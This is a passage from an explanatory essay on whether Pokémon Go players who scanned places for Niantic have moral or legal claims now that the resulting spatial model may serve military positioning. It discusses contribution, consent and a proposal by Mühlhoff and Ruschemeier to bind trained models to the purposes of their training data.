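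That conclusion goes slightly too far. If each player has no claim because the model would work without that player's data, then by the same reasoning all the players together have no claim, even though the early model might not have worked without them. More plausibly, a small contribution creates a small claim. Paying each player would be absurd, but the company could recognise the claims collectively, for instance by giving the towns that players mapped free access to the map for accessible navigation.

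The argument about pay is therefore weaker than it first seems, though it is stronger if the company concealed the commercial value of the scans. Someone who helps a neighbour carry a sofa has no claim to a wage, but may have a grievance if the neighbour was secretly charging a customer for the job.

### Contributing to a war

Delft ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven thinks players contributed to military applications "indirectly, perhaps minimally but still effectively", NL Times reports. He adds that it is hard to identify which parts of the model came from their scans, because developers combine many datasets and the model no longer contains traceable originals.

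A causal contribution doesn't make the players guilty of anything. People are usually responsible for helping with a harmful act only if they knew, or should have known, what they were helping with. A player who scanned a fountain in 2021 for an extra item didn't know that. Floris De Hingh, who called the news "tragic", has no reason to blame himself.

His complaint is better understood as an objection to being made to take part. A pacifist may refuse to give even one euro to a weapons fund, knowing that the fund won't miss it, because he doesn't want to contribute to weapons at all. If someone collects the euro for a playground and then gives it to the weapons fund, the pacifist has a legitimate grievance, however little difference the money makes.

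This argument has limits. People who sell steel or pay taxes also contribute to armies, and society doesn't let each of them veto the result. Taxpayers can at least vote, though, and steel sellers give up control of the metal in return for payment. Players had no vote on the Vantor partnership and weren't paid an amount that reflected defence use, but they did give the company a broad licence. Their interest in not taking part seems strong enough to justify asking them before using their scans for defence, but it doesn't give one player the right to stop the whole project.

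The strength of the players' complaint also depends on how much their scans still influence the model that Vantor might use, and Niantic Spatial hasn't disclosed this. Players who scanned after hearing about the military plans would have a much weaker complaint than those who scanned in 2021.

### Binding the model to a purpose

Data protection law does little for these objectors once a model contains no personal data. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes to close this gap by applying purpose limitation to models and anonymised datasets as well as to personal data.

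They illustrate the problem with an imaginary hospital. Psychiatric patients let researchers use their records and voice recordings to improve diagnosis, and the researchers train a model that predicts depression from speech. Because the model is anonymous, the hospital can sell it to an insurer, which then runs it on the voices of people who phone for a policy. Those callers were never patients, but they can be harmed by a model built from the patients' data. Anonymisation protected the patients' identities, but it also allowed their data to be used for something other than improving diagnosis.

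Under their proposal, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected the training data. The basic rule is a chain:

purposes of the use ⊆ purposes of the model ⊆ purposes of the data

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on its left must be included in what is on its right. A company that acquires a dataset would have to find out why people originally provided the data, even if it is now anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this backward accountability. The company would also have to assess in advance how others might misuse the model. If it found a high-risk use, it would have to register the model in a public database under the supervision of an authority. If the model was open for anyone to download, the authority could require the developer to keep it on the developer's own servers and control who used it.

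If this rule had applied when Niantic began collecting scans for AR experiences, a strict reading would have blocked their use for both delivery robots and military positioning, even if the finished model contained no trace of any player. Elsewhere, though, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier allow "compatible" purposes. Delivery might count as compatible, because it creates little additional danger for players or the public. Defence probably wouldn't, because it is further from the original purpose and could seriously harm people outside the training data.

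The advance assessment might have made a difference even without a ban. Niantic would have had to consider military customers before training its large model, and a former soldier's question to McClendon in November 2024 shows that outsiders could already foresee such customers. Registration would be less certain, because Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to tie it partly to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and that law exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Legislators would have to include defence explicitly in the new rule or base registration on how many people the model could affect.

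Under a strict rule, a model trained on several datasets could serve only the purposes they all share, so a small batch of game scans could limit a model built mostly from business customers' data. The rule would also block uses that few people mind, such as guiding blind pedestrians, unless someone had thought of them at the start. Most people who wrote web pages didn't intend them as training data for language models, so the same principle would threaten much of the AI industry. Companies would also have an incentive to declare purposes as broad as "spatial intelligence".

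Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier partly anticipate this last problem, since they want an authority, rather than the provider, to supervise the declared purposes. A workable version would also need a way to add a purpose later, for example by asking contributors or by showing the authority that the benefits outweigh the objections. Niantic Spatial could then apply to use the scans for deliveries, and it could train a separate model without the scans for defence customers. Vantor could still buy a positioning system, but De Hingh's scans wouldn't be part of it.
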